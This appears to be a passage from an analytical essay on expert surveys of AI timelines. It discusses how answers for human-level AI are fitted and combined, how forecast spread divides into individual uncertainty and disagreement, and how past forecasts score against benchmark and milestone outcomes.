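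Combining the formats seems defensible as long as the organisers also publish the separate results for each format. The case for combining HLMI and FAOL is weaker. Selective citation is a real problem, but the organisers could also address it by always giving both dates in the same sentence. In December 2024, AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* described the reanalysis as an improvement. Portfolio nevertheless reported the next round's results as two dates, 2042 and 2098.

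The reanalysis has also made such choices easier to check. The earlier analysis used notebooks that someone had to run by hand in an undocumented order. Adamczewski replaced them with open code that lets anyone change the curve, the scoring rule or the averaging method and see the effect on the date.

### Curves that always reach 100%

Like the gamma curve, the interpolated distributions always approach 100% eventually, so all these methods assume that the milestone will arrive.

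Recording "never" as 100,000,000 years hardly helps. Suppose Ana had answered 5, 20 and "never". Every ordinary gamma curve is at 100% by year 100,000,000, so the last answer adds the same squared error, 0.01, to all of them. The best fit is therefore the curve through her first two answers, which reaches 90% soon after year 50. This is almost the same curve as for the original Ana, who expects HLMI within 50 years with 90% probability. Grace and colleagues report that their results were insensitive to the number they chose to stand for "never". We would expect this if the answer mostly doesn't affect the fit, so it isn't evidence that the method handles doubt well.

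An analyst could let each curve level off below 100% by multiplying it by the probability that the event ever happens. That adds another unknown, and the analyst can't tell from three dates whether a respondent expects a long delay or expects the event never to happen. The survey would need a separate question about that probability.

Even a small doubt that HLMI will ever arrive could noticeably delay the headline date. Suppose the average respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance of never arriving, and the fitted curves describe only the other 90%. The real 50% date is then the year when the published curve reaches about 56%, since 0.9 × 0.56 ≈ 0.5. On a straight line between the published 50% and 80% points, that year is 2059 instead of 2047. The actual curve is probably steeper just after 2047, which would make the delay shorter. The 80% date would move much further, because the published curve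 would have to reach 89%, and it reaches only 80% in 2110.

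## What the spread of answers says that a median year does not

Suppose two forecasters, Dana and Eli, both give HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, the headline year of the 2023 survey. Dana's 10% and 90% years are 2040 and 2055, while Eli's are 2029 and 2110. Reporting only their medians would hide this difference.

They should make very different plans for 2030. If Eli spreads his probability evenly between his 10% and 50% years, he gives HLMI about a 12% chance by then. Dana's answers are consistent with any chance up to 10%, but a bell-shaped curve through her 10% and 50% years puts it at about 0.1%. Suppose a government can buy a safeguard that has to be in place by 2030 and would prevent a loss 20 times its cost. The purchase makes sense if the chance is above 5%, so Eli should recommend it and Dana shouldn't. Eli also sees roughly a 35% chance that HLMI still won't exist in 2070, while Dana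 sees less than 10%.

So the 10% and 90% years can matter more than the median. The width of the range is much less useful on its own. Eli's range is 81 years wide, but so is a range from 2129 to 2210, and nobody with that forecast would buy the safeguard. The spread is more informative than a median only if "spread" means the outer years themselves, which also show where the range lies.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord applies this argument to real forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent forecaster of early dates, considers 2028 the single most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But he sees only a 27% chance of it by then, his median is 2030, and his 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. His forecast gives 28% to the current US presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to all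 later ones. On this forecast, someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. In a later interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he said he couldn't rule out its arriving within nine months.

### Uncertainty within people and disagreement between them

A wide spread in a group's forecast can arise because each person is unsure, because people disagree, or both. The law of total variance separates the two. Pick a forecaster i at random, then draw a date T from that person's distribution. The variance of the result is

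Var(T) = E[Var(T | i)] + Var(E[T | i])

The first term is the average variance of the individual distributions, or within-person uncertainty. The second is the variance of the individual means, or between-person disagreement.

The table shows three invented pairs of forecasters. In each pair, both people are equally unsure.

| Mean dates of the pair | Each person's standard deviation | Variance within people | Variance between people | Total variance |
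|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 and 2050 | 14.1 years | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 2040 and 2060 | 10 years | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 2036 and 2064 | 2 years | 4 | 196 | 200 |

Every pair has an average date of 2050 and a total standard deviation of about 14 years, but a planner should treat the pairs differently. The forecasters who both say 2050 agree, so only new evidence can narrow their range. Those who say 2036 and 2064 are each almost certain, so at least one of them is badly wrong. Asking for their reasons might reveal which, and by the early 2040s everyone will know whether the 2036 forecast was wrong.

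A reader who can't tell which expert is right has to treat the disagreement as part of her own uncertainty. *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity* (Lahiri, Peng and Sheng, 2021) studies this situation for a policy maker with access to several expert forecasts. Ord reaches a similar conclusion about AI, arguing that anyone with a narrow forecast must think it very unlikely that equally well-informed people see things more clearly than she does. This argument is weaker if the reader has good reason to trust some experts more, such as a better record on similar questions.

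Knowing how unsure each person is can also make a disagreement look smaller. Ord compares the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians are far apart, but their distributions overlap heavily. He suspects that many arguments about timelines are between people describing different parts of much the same distribution. One person may stress that AI could transform the world within a few years and another that it will more likely take ten or twenty, but these claims are compatible.

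### LEAP's half-and-half result

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) divides the variance in this way for LEAP's first three waves. Across all the questions that let the 339 experts express uncertainty, 49% of the variance came from each forecaster's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between forecasters.

On these questions, panelists gave a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile for a quantity at a set date. The researchers combined the forecasts into a "pooled distribution", meant to represent all the outcomes that the average expert predicts. They then split its variance into the two parts. Three percentiles don't determine the variance of a person's forecast, so the split depends partly on the shape the researchers assume for each forecast, especially in the tails.

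One question was what share of US ride-hailing trips autonomous vehicles will provide in 2030. The median answers for the 25th and 75th percentiles were 8% and 35%, which gives an idea of how unsure a typical expert was. The middle half of the experts' medians ran from 10% to 40%, which shows how much they disagreed. The middle half of the pooled distribution, which includes both the uncertainty and the disagreement, ran from about 7% to 46%.

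| Question | Group | Within people | Between people | Middle half of the pooled distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous share of ride-hailing trips, 2030 | Experts | 53% | 47% | 7% to 46% |
| Same | Superforecasters | 52% | 48% | 3% to 25% |
| Same | Public | 34% | 66% | 4% to 31% |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of new drug sales, 2030 | Experts | 41% | 59% | 2% to 16% |
| Same, 2040 | Experts | 48% | 52% | 8% to 54% |

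These shares show how the spread divides between disagreement among people and each person's own uncertainty, but they don't measure its size. Superforecasters and experts have nearly the same split on autonomous vehicles, but the superforecasters' pooled range is about half as wide as the experts'. Across all questions, within-person uncertainty explains 37% of the variation among the public. That could mean members of the public disagree more than experts do, or that each of them is more certain.

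The experts' professions explain little of their disagreement. Murphy and colleagues made 408 pairwise comparisons among computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and only 7.8% showed a significant difference, not much more than the 5% expected by chance. Yet individual experts can be far apart, even on whether a consensus exists. One wrote, "I believe that there is wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI," while another called the rapid scenario "unhinged".

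A similar analysis can show which disagreements matter for a particular decision. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, experts expect annual US growth of about 4% if AI progress is rapid, compared with an overall median forecast of 2.5%. The variance decomposition suggests that they disagree about the economy mainly because they expect different effects from highly capable AI, rather than different arrival dates. If so, a more precise date would be of little use to a finance ministry.

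LEAP's result doesn't necessarily apply to the date of HLMI, because most of its examples are percentages, which can't go above 100, whereas a date can be arbitrarily late.

### The range of opinion in ESPAI

Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 ESPAI answers directly measures how much respondents disagreed about dates. For automation by 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%, so a quarter considered it almost impossible and another quarter thought it more likely than not. For 2103, the middle half gave probabilities from 25% to 100%.

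Many of these forecasts will look inaccurate whatever happens by 2048, because, as Grace and colleagues point out, only a limited number of such different answers can be close to the truth.

The range runs from 1% to 60% partly because Adamczewski pooled the task and occupation questions. But researchers also disagree widely when answering the same question in the same format. Among the half of respondents given fixed years, the middle 70% of answers put the chance of HLMI within 20 years between 4% and 75%.

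Respondents may not realise how much their forecasts differ. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, and 10% answered "a lot" and 44% "not much".

The survey's published graphs can give a similar impression of agreement because they show the average curve inside a narrow shaded band, a 95% bootstrap confidence interval. Analysts make this band by repeatedly drawing a new sample of the same size from the respondents, allowing repeats, and seeing how much the average curve changes. The band shows how precisely the survey has measured the average opinion of researchers like those who answered, not how much they disagree or how close the average is to the truth.

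If individual answers for year 20 have a standard deviation of about 34 points, the average of 1,714 answers has a standard error of 0.8 points. The 95% band for that average is then about 3 points wide, while the middle 70% of answers span 71 points.

The band also gets narrower as more people answer, even if they disagree as much as before. The HLMI sample grew from 461 people in 2022 to 1,714 in 2023, which alone would make the band about half as wide. Grace and colleagues warn in their graph's caption that the 2023 band is thinner because the sample was larger, not because predictions converged.

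They also drew a random selection of individual curves to show the range. Adamczewski replaces these curves and the band with a shaded area for the middle half of respondents. He has "very high" confidence that this is an improvement, higher than for any of his other changes. An area containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire graph.

Individual forecasts also show differences that the average curve can't. An average of 50% could mean that everyone sees even odds, or that half the group answers 0% and the other half 100%. Adamczewski found something close to the second case in the FAOL forecasts for 2080 and 2100, where one large cluster is near 0% and another is near 100%. The HLMI forecasts have no such division.

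### Why years are a poor unit for spread

A few very late answers can almost entirely determine the variance of dates in years, even though variance seems the obvious measure of spread. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 29 of the 100 most cited AI authors replied. Their 50% years had a median of 2050, a mean of 2072 and a standard deviation of 110 years. If the answers followed a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation, about two-thirds would fall between 1962 and 2182, a range that begins half a century before the survey.

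The figures also don't show that the authors disagreed widely. If 28 of them had answered 2050 and one had answered 2650, the median would be 2050, the mean about 2071 and the standard deviation 111 years. The real answers were surely more varied than that, but we can't establish this from the published mean and standard deviation.

The problem is worse in ESPAI because a huge number stands for "never". In 2023 the mean 50% date for FAOL was about 784,000 years away. Under the law of total variance, almost all the variance in such answers would count as disagreement.

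Percentile ranges avoid this, but they don't add up the way variances do, so they can't divide the spread into shares.

Analysts can use the logarithm of the waiting time to estimate how much of the variance in forecasts comes from each person's own uncertainty and how much from disagreement between people. In the fixed-probabilities half, the median answers for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI were 5, 20 and 50 years, so a typical person's 80% range spans a factor of ten. The middle 70% of answers for the 50% chance run from 7 to 50 years, a factor of about seven. If both spreads are normal on a logarithmic scale, about 47% of the variance is within people and 53% is between them.

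Another option is to choose one date and use the probabilities for it. If p is each person's probability and p̄ the average, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The left-hand side is the total uncertainty about whether the event will have happened by that date. The right-hand side is the average uncertainty within people plus the disagreement between them. For HLMI within 20 years, the fixed-years group gave an average probability of 35%, so the total is about 0.23. Disagreement between people, with a standard deviation of 34 points, accounts for about 0.12 of this, again roughly half.

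Both results are rough estimates from published percentiles, but they are close to LEAP's. This may be a coincidence, because the same logarithmic calculation for FAOL gives a very different split. The typical range there runs from 40 to 100 years, while the middle 70% of the 50% dates run from 20 to 200 years, so only about 9% of the variance is within people. Even if the typical range spanned a factor of five, that share would be only about a quarter. This split fits the two clusters that Adamczewski found, and it means "half and half" isn't a general rule for AI forecasts.

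### When a decision needs one number

Planners often need a single year, for example to set the deadline for a law or a research programme. The median is the right choice if being a year late is as harmful as being a year early. If one is worse, another percentile is better.

Suppose each year of being ready too early costs a and each year of being ready too late costs b. Moving the deadline back by a year saves a if HLMI hasn't arrived by the deadline, and costs b if it has. These balance at the year when the cumulative probability is

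F = a / (a + b)

If being late is nine times as bad as being early, F is 10%. The best deadline is then 2040 for Dana and 2029 for Eli, though both have the same median, so the planner needs the forecaster's spread to choose a single deadline.

Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, and he sees about a one in five chance of transformative AI within that time. He therefore values a book project at about 80% of what it would be worth if it couldn't come too late. He couldn't have calculated this discount from his median of 2038 alone.

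A single year can also mislead people who have no decision to make. Ord thinks almost everyone would understand "4 years" as something like "between 3 and 5 years". When the year passes without the predicted event, they may dismiss the forecaster, even if she said it was only the middle of a wide range.

For a short summary, Adamczewski recommends giving two points on the curve instead of the median, such as that experts think full automation unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. This is better than giving one year, but it still depends on the analyst's choices. The original HLMI curve reaches 20% in 2031, 17 years earlier. A government that read only his summary might therefore feel less urgency than the HLMI answers justify. The two points also come from a single combined curve, so they don't show how much individual researchers disagree.

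A wide range is also no reason for planners to pick whichever year they prefer. Ord compares a planner who does this to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also consider no eruption credible.

### Whether the spread can be trusted

The question format can change the shape of the curve as well as its position, so the spread is open to the same doubt as the median. The fixed-years answers for HLMI also stop too early to give a typical 80% range.

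However, some facts about the spread hold in both formats. In each half of the 2023 sample, at least 15% of respondents gave HLMI an even chance or better within ten years, and at least 15% gave it no more than an even chance within 40 years. But the median 50% date is 20 years away in one format and 40 in the other. So for HLMI, the existence of large groups with very early and very late forecasts is better established than the median.

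People's ranges may also be too narrow, as they often are in experiments. That would make the reported spread an underestimate, but it's no reason to publish only the median, which readers may take as a forecast with hardly any spread. It would also make the half-and-half split less reliable. If experts' ranges should be 1.6 times as wide, as in the earlier illustration for Ana, their within-person variance should be about 2.6 times as large, and the within-person share in LEAP would rise from 49% to about 71%. Random noise in people's answers has a similar effect, because it makes them appear to disagree more than they do. The real share due to disagreement may therefore be well below half.

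A more basic objection is that people may be answering different questions. Ord notes that even one person's definition of AGI is usually so vague that she might struggle to say which year it arrived, even after the event. He mentions a February 2026 *Nature* article that argued existing systems already qualify. Two people who expect the same technical progress could name dates decades apart if one accepts that article's definition and the other requires a machine that can do every job.

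Some of the disagreement about AGI and HLMI surely comes from respondents reading the terms differently. But precise wording evidently doesn't remove most of the disagreement. LEAP's question about autonomous vehicles specifies the country, the year, the kind of trip and the level of automation, and 47% of the experts' variance still came from disagreement. For HLMI, organisers could estimate how much comes from different readings by asking respondents which of several concrete systems would count, then comparing dates only among people who chose the same ones.

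### Wording as a third source of variance

The law of total variance can also include question wording. The total variance is then the average variance within each person's forecast, plus the variance between people who saw the same wording, plus the variance between the averages for each wording.

For HLMI, the median 50% dates in the two formats differ by a factor of two. On the logarithmic scale used above, and assuming that answers in the fixed-years half are as spread out as those in the fixed-probabilities half, the format accounts for about 7% of the total variance, uncertainty within people for 44%, and disagreement between them for 49%. Whether the question asks about tasks or occupations matters more. In the fixed-probabilities half, the median date is 20 years away for tasks and 70 for occupations, and if we count both questions equally, this difference in wording accounts for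 about a fifth of the total variance. That share is only meaningful if respondents take both questions to be about the same event.

Even a 7% share matters because the effect of the format, unlike sampling error, doesn't shrink as the sample grows. For HLMI within 20 years, sampling error is about 1.6 points either way, while the median answer is 50% in one format and 30% in the other, or 10 points either side of their midpoint. A band that included the choice of format would be about six times as wide as the bootstrap band.

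Adamczewski acknowledges that some of the range he plots comes from wording. He writes that purists might prefer to call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree. Plotting the middle half of the answers separately for each format would show the differences between formats and the differences among experts on one graph. If these ranges overlapped but the medians were far apart, the headline year would depend on the question, but the range of opinion mostly would not.

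## Checks of the forecasts against what happened

The two halves of the ESPAI sample gave different dates for HLMI, and only outcomes can show which dates were more accurate. HLMI has no outcome yet, but some of the dates respondents gave for narrower milestones have passed. Other groups have collected more recent forecasts with known results.

### Scoring a probability and scoring a date

For a probability p that something will happen by a fixed date, the usual score is the squared error

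(p − o)²

where o is 1 if it happened in time and 0 if it didn't. The average over many forecasts is the Brier score. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that domain experts in the XPT, its 2022 tournament, gave this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. The experts' squared error was 0.914², or about 0.84, and the superforecasters' was about 0.95. If no system had reached that level, both squared errors would have been below 0.01.

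A stated date needs a different rule, called pinball loss. Suppose a forecaster names d as the date by which an event has probability τ, and the event happens at date y. Her loss is

τ × (y − d) if the event comes after d

(1 − τ) × (d − y) if the event comes before d

For a 10% date, the penalty for each year that the date is too late is nine times the penalty for each year that it is too early. The best answer is therefore the year when the forecaster's cumulative probability reaches 10%, by the same reasoning as for the planner choosing a deadline.

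Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022) concerns a programming contest for school students. The question resolved to 3 February 2025, earlier than all three dates in the combined forecast of 42 people.

| Probability | Stated date | Days too late | Weight | Loss in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 March 2025 | 26 | 0.75 | 19.5 |
| 50% | 28 November 2025 | 298 | 0.5 | 149 |
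| 75% | 17 December 2026 | 682 | 0.25 | 170.5 |

The total loss is 339 days, a figure useful only for comparison with another forecast of the same event. The forecast may still have been good, because a calibrated forecaster should see one event in four arrive before her 25% date.

Neither scoring rule favours one format over the other, because for a complete curve, twice the average pinball loss over all probabilities equals the sum of the squared errors over all dates. The formats differ in practice because an analyst can score a probability for 2026 at the end of that year, whether or not the milestone has arrived, but can't finish scoring a stated date until the milestone arrives.

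### Why one milestone is too few

If a milestone arrives before a researcher's 10% date, she may have chosen the date badly, or the one-in-ten chance may have come up. If it doesn't arrive by then, we also learn little, because that would happen 90% of the time if the real chance was 10%, and 80% of the time if it was 20%.

Even with 20 milestones, it is hard to tell whether a forecaster's 10% dates are accurate. If each milestone has a 10% chance of arriving by its date and the milestones are independent, five or more will arrive by their dates about 4% of the time. If the real chance is 20%, this will happen about 37% of the time, so treating five early arrivals as the sign of a bad forecast would usually miss the error.

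A check of the forecasts must include milestones that haven't arrived, because the ones that arrive early can be scored first. Suppose a researcher correctly gives each of 100 milestones a 10% chance of arriving within five years. After five years about ten will have arrived, all of them before her median date. An analyst who looked only at those ten would wrongly conclude that her dates were far too late.

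### The milestones from 2016

Patrick Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 ESPAI forecasts for the 32 narrow tasks, using only the answers to the 10/50/90 question. The survey called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Levermore could only check what someone had publicly achieved. To allow for that year, he compared forecasts for early 2022, 5.5 years after the survey, with achievements up to February 2023.

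He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine milestones by then, and judged that ten had happened. Some of these judgements are debatable, and his own 90% range was 7 to 15.

The match is close partly because two errors offset each other. The median answers gave eight of the milestones at least an even chance, and Levermore's rough probabilities imply that about five of the eight should have happened, but only four did. The four that did not happen were StarCraft, Angry Birds, Atari games after 20 minutes of training, and folding laundry. Of the other 24 milestones, about four should have happened and six did, including transcribing speech and writing simple Python code. With so few milestones, chance could explain both differences.

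The researchers' Brier score was 0.21. Levermore compares this with the 0.25 that someone would get by always answering 50%, but a forecaster who gave every milestone a 30% chance would have scored about 0.215. The researchers were therefore good at predicting how many milestones would be reached, but they scored hardly better than that forecaster, even though they could give each milestone a different probability.

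The researchers knew something about the order in which the milestones would be reached. Their forecasts scored 0.21, and when Levermore shuffled them among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31. That was a single shuffle, but the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, which is still worse. Multiplying or dividing all the predicted waits by 1.2 also worsened the score, to 0.25 and 0.24 respectively. This is weak evidence that the dates were right to within 20%, because so many median answers are 5 or 10 years that a small change can move several milestones across the cutoff together.

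In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander graded the same list and counted six milestones that came before their median dates and six that came after. He counted the high-school history essay as achieved, but Levermore did not. Alexander's count is biased towards early arrivals, because in 2023 a milestone with a median date of 2026 could already be early but couldn't yet be late. The eight milestones whose median dates had passed by Levermore's cutoff are a fairer test, and half of them had been achieved by then.

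### The same milestones in 2022

In 2023, Alexander also graded the forecasts that researchers gave in summer 2022. All the median dates were in 2024 or later, so he could only have found milestones that arrived before their median date. He found nine, which makes these forecasts look much worse.

His other figure is more informative. Eight of the nine milestones had arrived before the researchers' 10% date, whereas if the forecasts were well calibrated, only about three of all 32 milestones would ever arrive that early.

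AI had already reached some of those milestones when the survey went out. Grace and colleagues explain that AI Impacts kept every task from 2016, whether or not they thought AI had already achieved it. Alexander dates the poker milestone to 2019, but the median respondent expected it in 2027. An answer like that doesn't test foresight, because it shows that people either didn't know the state of the field or doubted that the question was meant literally.

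ChatGPT met five more milestones about three months after the survey closed. The researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years. This was a real failure of prediction, but the five errors were close to a single error, because anyone who didn't foresee a capable chatbot would get all five wrong.

Alexander suspects that many respondents give a length of time that sounds right for a hard problem, regardless of when they are asked. Someone who always says "six years" will look prescient if surveyed six years before the breakthrough, but not three months before. If he is right, the good score in 2016 was partly luck. The later surveys fit this suspicion. When Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016, the expected dates for 15 of them had moved later, despite the progress in between.

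The 2022 dates were too late even though they appear to come from the fixed-probabilities half of the sample, which usually gives earlier dates.

### Scoring the two formats against each other

No published study seems to have compared the two formats on milestones with known outcomes. When Levermore wrote, none of the fixed years had arrived. The earliest, ten years after the 2016 survey, came in mid-2026, so a comparison is now possible.

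AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median answers of both halves for all 32 tasks. The fixed-probabilities half put the 50% date within ten years for 28 of them. The fixed-years half gave only 16 of them a chance of 50% or more by then. Adding up the median probabilities gives an expected count of about 13 milestones by mid-2026 for the fixed-years half. For the other half, straight lines between the three median dates give about 18 or 19. (Where ten years is beyond the 90% date, this calculation uses 95%.)

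Levermore's ten milestones can show how much the result depends on the missing ones. The table gives Brier scores for the ten-year forecasts, calculated from the same medians.

| Milestones scored | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| The ten that Levermore judged reached | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| All 32, assuming no others by mid-2026 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The fixed-probabilities half scores better on the ten successes alone, as it was bound to, because it gave most of them higher probabilities. If the other 22 are counted as failures, the fixed-years half scores better.

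The assumption in the last row is surely wrong, since AI has improved a great deal since February 2023. A few more successes could reverse the result. The two formats gave very different forecasts for telephone banking, Atari after 20 minutes of training, Go with no more practice games than a human has played, and the history essay. If those four had become feasible by mid-2026 and nothing else had, the scores would be about 0.23 for fixed probabilities and 0.26 for fixed years.

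Including other milestones would hardly change the comparison. The half of respondents asked about fixed years gave a 5% chance that AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest within ten years, and the other half's dates imply about 7%. The 2025 Olympiad result makes it plausible that AI has reached that level too, in which case both halves were badly wrong by almost the same amount.

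In a proper study, several judges who hadn't seen the forecasts would first decide which of the 32 tasks were feasible by mid-2026, and separately mark those that nobody seems to have tried. The obvious problem is Angry Birds, which may lack a champion program because the leading labs haven't been interested in it. The analyst would then convert each respondent's three dates into a probability for mid-2026 and compare its squared error with that of the probabilities the other half of respondents gave directly.

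The analyst should estimate the margin of error by resampling tasks as well as respondents. Each half of the 2016 sample had fewer than 30 people per task, but the larger uncertainty comes from having only 32 tasks, many of which depend on the same technology.

Later surveys offer more answers, but some of their forecasts cannot be checked yet. The public data from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) contain around 250 estimates for each task, but the earliest fixed year for most tasks is 2033. Until then, an analyst would have to guess how the fixed-years curves rise from zero. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues is more useful for now, because two of its three fixed dates for narrow tasks have passed and it asked about public achievement, which is easier to judge than feasibility.

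### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

More recent forecasts mostly concern benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people who answered a survey by the AI Digest. Most had seen the survey on social media or in a newsletter. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, so they were not typical researchers.

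| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
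| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Forecasts were too low for OSWorld, Cybench and especially revenue, too high for software repairs and public concern, and almost exactly right for the other two. Forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

The wording of the revenue question also included a starting figure that was too low. The form gave $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Someone who expected revenue to triple would have answered about $14 billion from the printed figure and about $19 billion from the correct one. Epoch AI points out that even $19 billion would have been far too low.

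The same survey asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings went up. The Brier score for these median answers is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to every question, and nearly two-thirds of it comes from the 30% forecast.

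In the XPT, the superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that AI reached on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. These are probably the chances they gave to a score at least that high. If so, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's answers could fall anywhere from 0% to 100% and would average 50%, so a single answer of 20% is unremarkable. Four low answers, including the one on the Olympiad, look much worse, but only if the four outcomes are fairly independent.

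LEAP panelists' forecasts of the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 are still open. The 80% time horizon is the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an AI system can complete with 80% success. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes this figure, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey began on 20 April 2026. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

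Because the question is about the longest horizon achieved, a later model can only raise the answer, unless METR revises its measurements. The public's median is already too low, and the experts' will be too if any model in the rest of the year improves on Mythos by more than about 10%. The survey stayed open until 11 May, so a few panelists may have seen the new result before they answered.

### Whether fixed dates make forecasts late

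Most of these questions fix the date and ask for a probability or a value, and the answers about AI capabilities were more often too low than too high. These results don't yet show that the fixed-years format makes forecasts too late, or that ESPAI's earlier HLMI date of about 2040 is the better one. The main reason is that nobody asked a comparable group the same questions in the other format.

The dates people forecast were often too late as well, as with the informatics Olympiad and the 2022 ESPAI milestones. The mathematics Olympiad may be another example, since the Institute's graph shows forecasts of the year in which AI would win gold. If so, the 2.3% and 8.6% come from date forecasts, and the most striking error in the tournament is as much evidence against asking for dates as against asking for probabilities.

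The choice of questions also makes people more likely to appear to underestimate AI. Organisers tend to ask about benchmarks that current systems fail and that companies are working hard to beat. Tasks that companies neglect, like Angry Birds, rarely appear on new lists of questions. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can also resolve early as a yes but not as a no.

The outcomes are correlated as well. If n outcomes all have a correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as

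n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the 32 ESPAI milestones are worth between four and five independent tests. With a correlation of 0.5, the four AI results from the XPT are worth fewer than two. The correlation is unknown, but one chatbot reached five milestones at once, so it is unlikely to be small.

Forecasters asked about fixed dates sometimes expect too much progress. In the XPT, superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The outcome was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did. If asking about a fixed date made people cautious about technology in general, we would expect these forecasts to underestimate progress.

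A simpler explanation is that people misjudged how fast each technology would advance. Across the XPT as a whole, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend, or one that assumed no change.

It's also unclear how far accuracy on near-term questions carries over to distant ones. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 of 172 XPT questions that have resolved. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on the risks humanity faces by 2100. A question format that proves more accurate for laundry and history essays in 2026 may not be more accurate for HLMI.
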